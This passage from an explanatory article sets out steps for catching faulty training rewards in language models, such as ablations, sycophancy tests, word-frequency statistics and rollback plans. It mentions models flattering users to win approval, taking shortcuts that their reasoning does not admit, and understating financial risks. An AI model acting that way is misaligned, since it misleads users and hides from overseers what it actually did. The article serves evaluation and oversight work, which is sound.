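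2. Test the combined model, and if possible train versions that each leave out one change. With six changes, this takes seven runs including the full version, whereas testing every combination would take 64.

3. Score the old and new models with both the old and new signals. If OpenAI is right about its primary reward, GPT-4o's score on that reward alone might have fallen even while users' ratings rose.

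4. Use at least one measure that has no counterpart in the reward, and test for the bad habits a new reward seems likely to encourage. For a reward based on users' approval, sycophancy is an obvious candidate.

5. Compare how often the two models use particular words and phrases, with and without any special instructions. Suppose a word appears in one reply in 1,000 and its use rises by 175%. For a word chosen in advance, 10,000 replies from each model give about an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% level. To scan 50,000 words without raising many false alarms, developers would need about 40,000 replies from each.

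6. Label every reused reply with the model and the reward that produced it. When a reward turns out to be faulty, developers can then find the affected data without having to guess which words to search for.

7. Count shortcuts by examining what the model did, and compare the result with what its reasoning admits. A fall in admissions is good news only if the shortcuts have fallen too.

8. Decide in advance how much unexplained doubt among expert testers is enough to delay a release, and keep the previous model ready. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in about a day because it still had the earlier version.

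A check at release comes too late for the next model if that model is already in training, as GPT-5.5 was. Whoever finds a faulty reward also needs to know which current training runs use it, or use data from models trained with it, and then decide whether to restart them. Restarting a large run would be hard to justify just to get rid of goblins, but it might be justified if the model had learned to understate financial risks.
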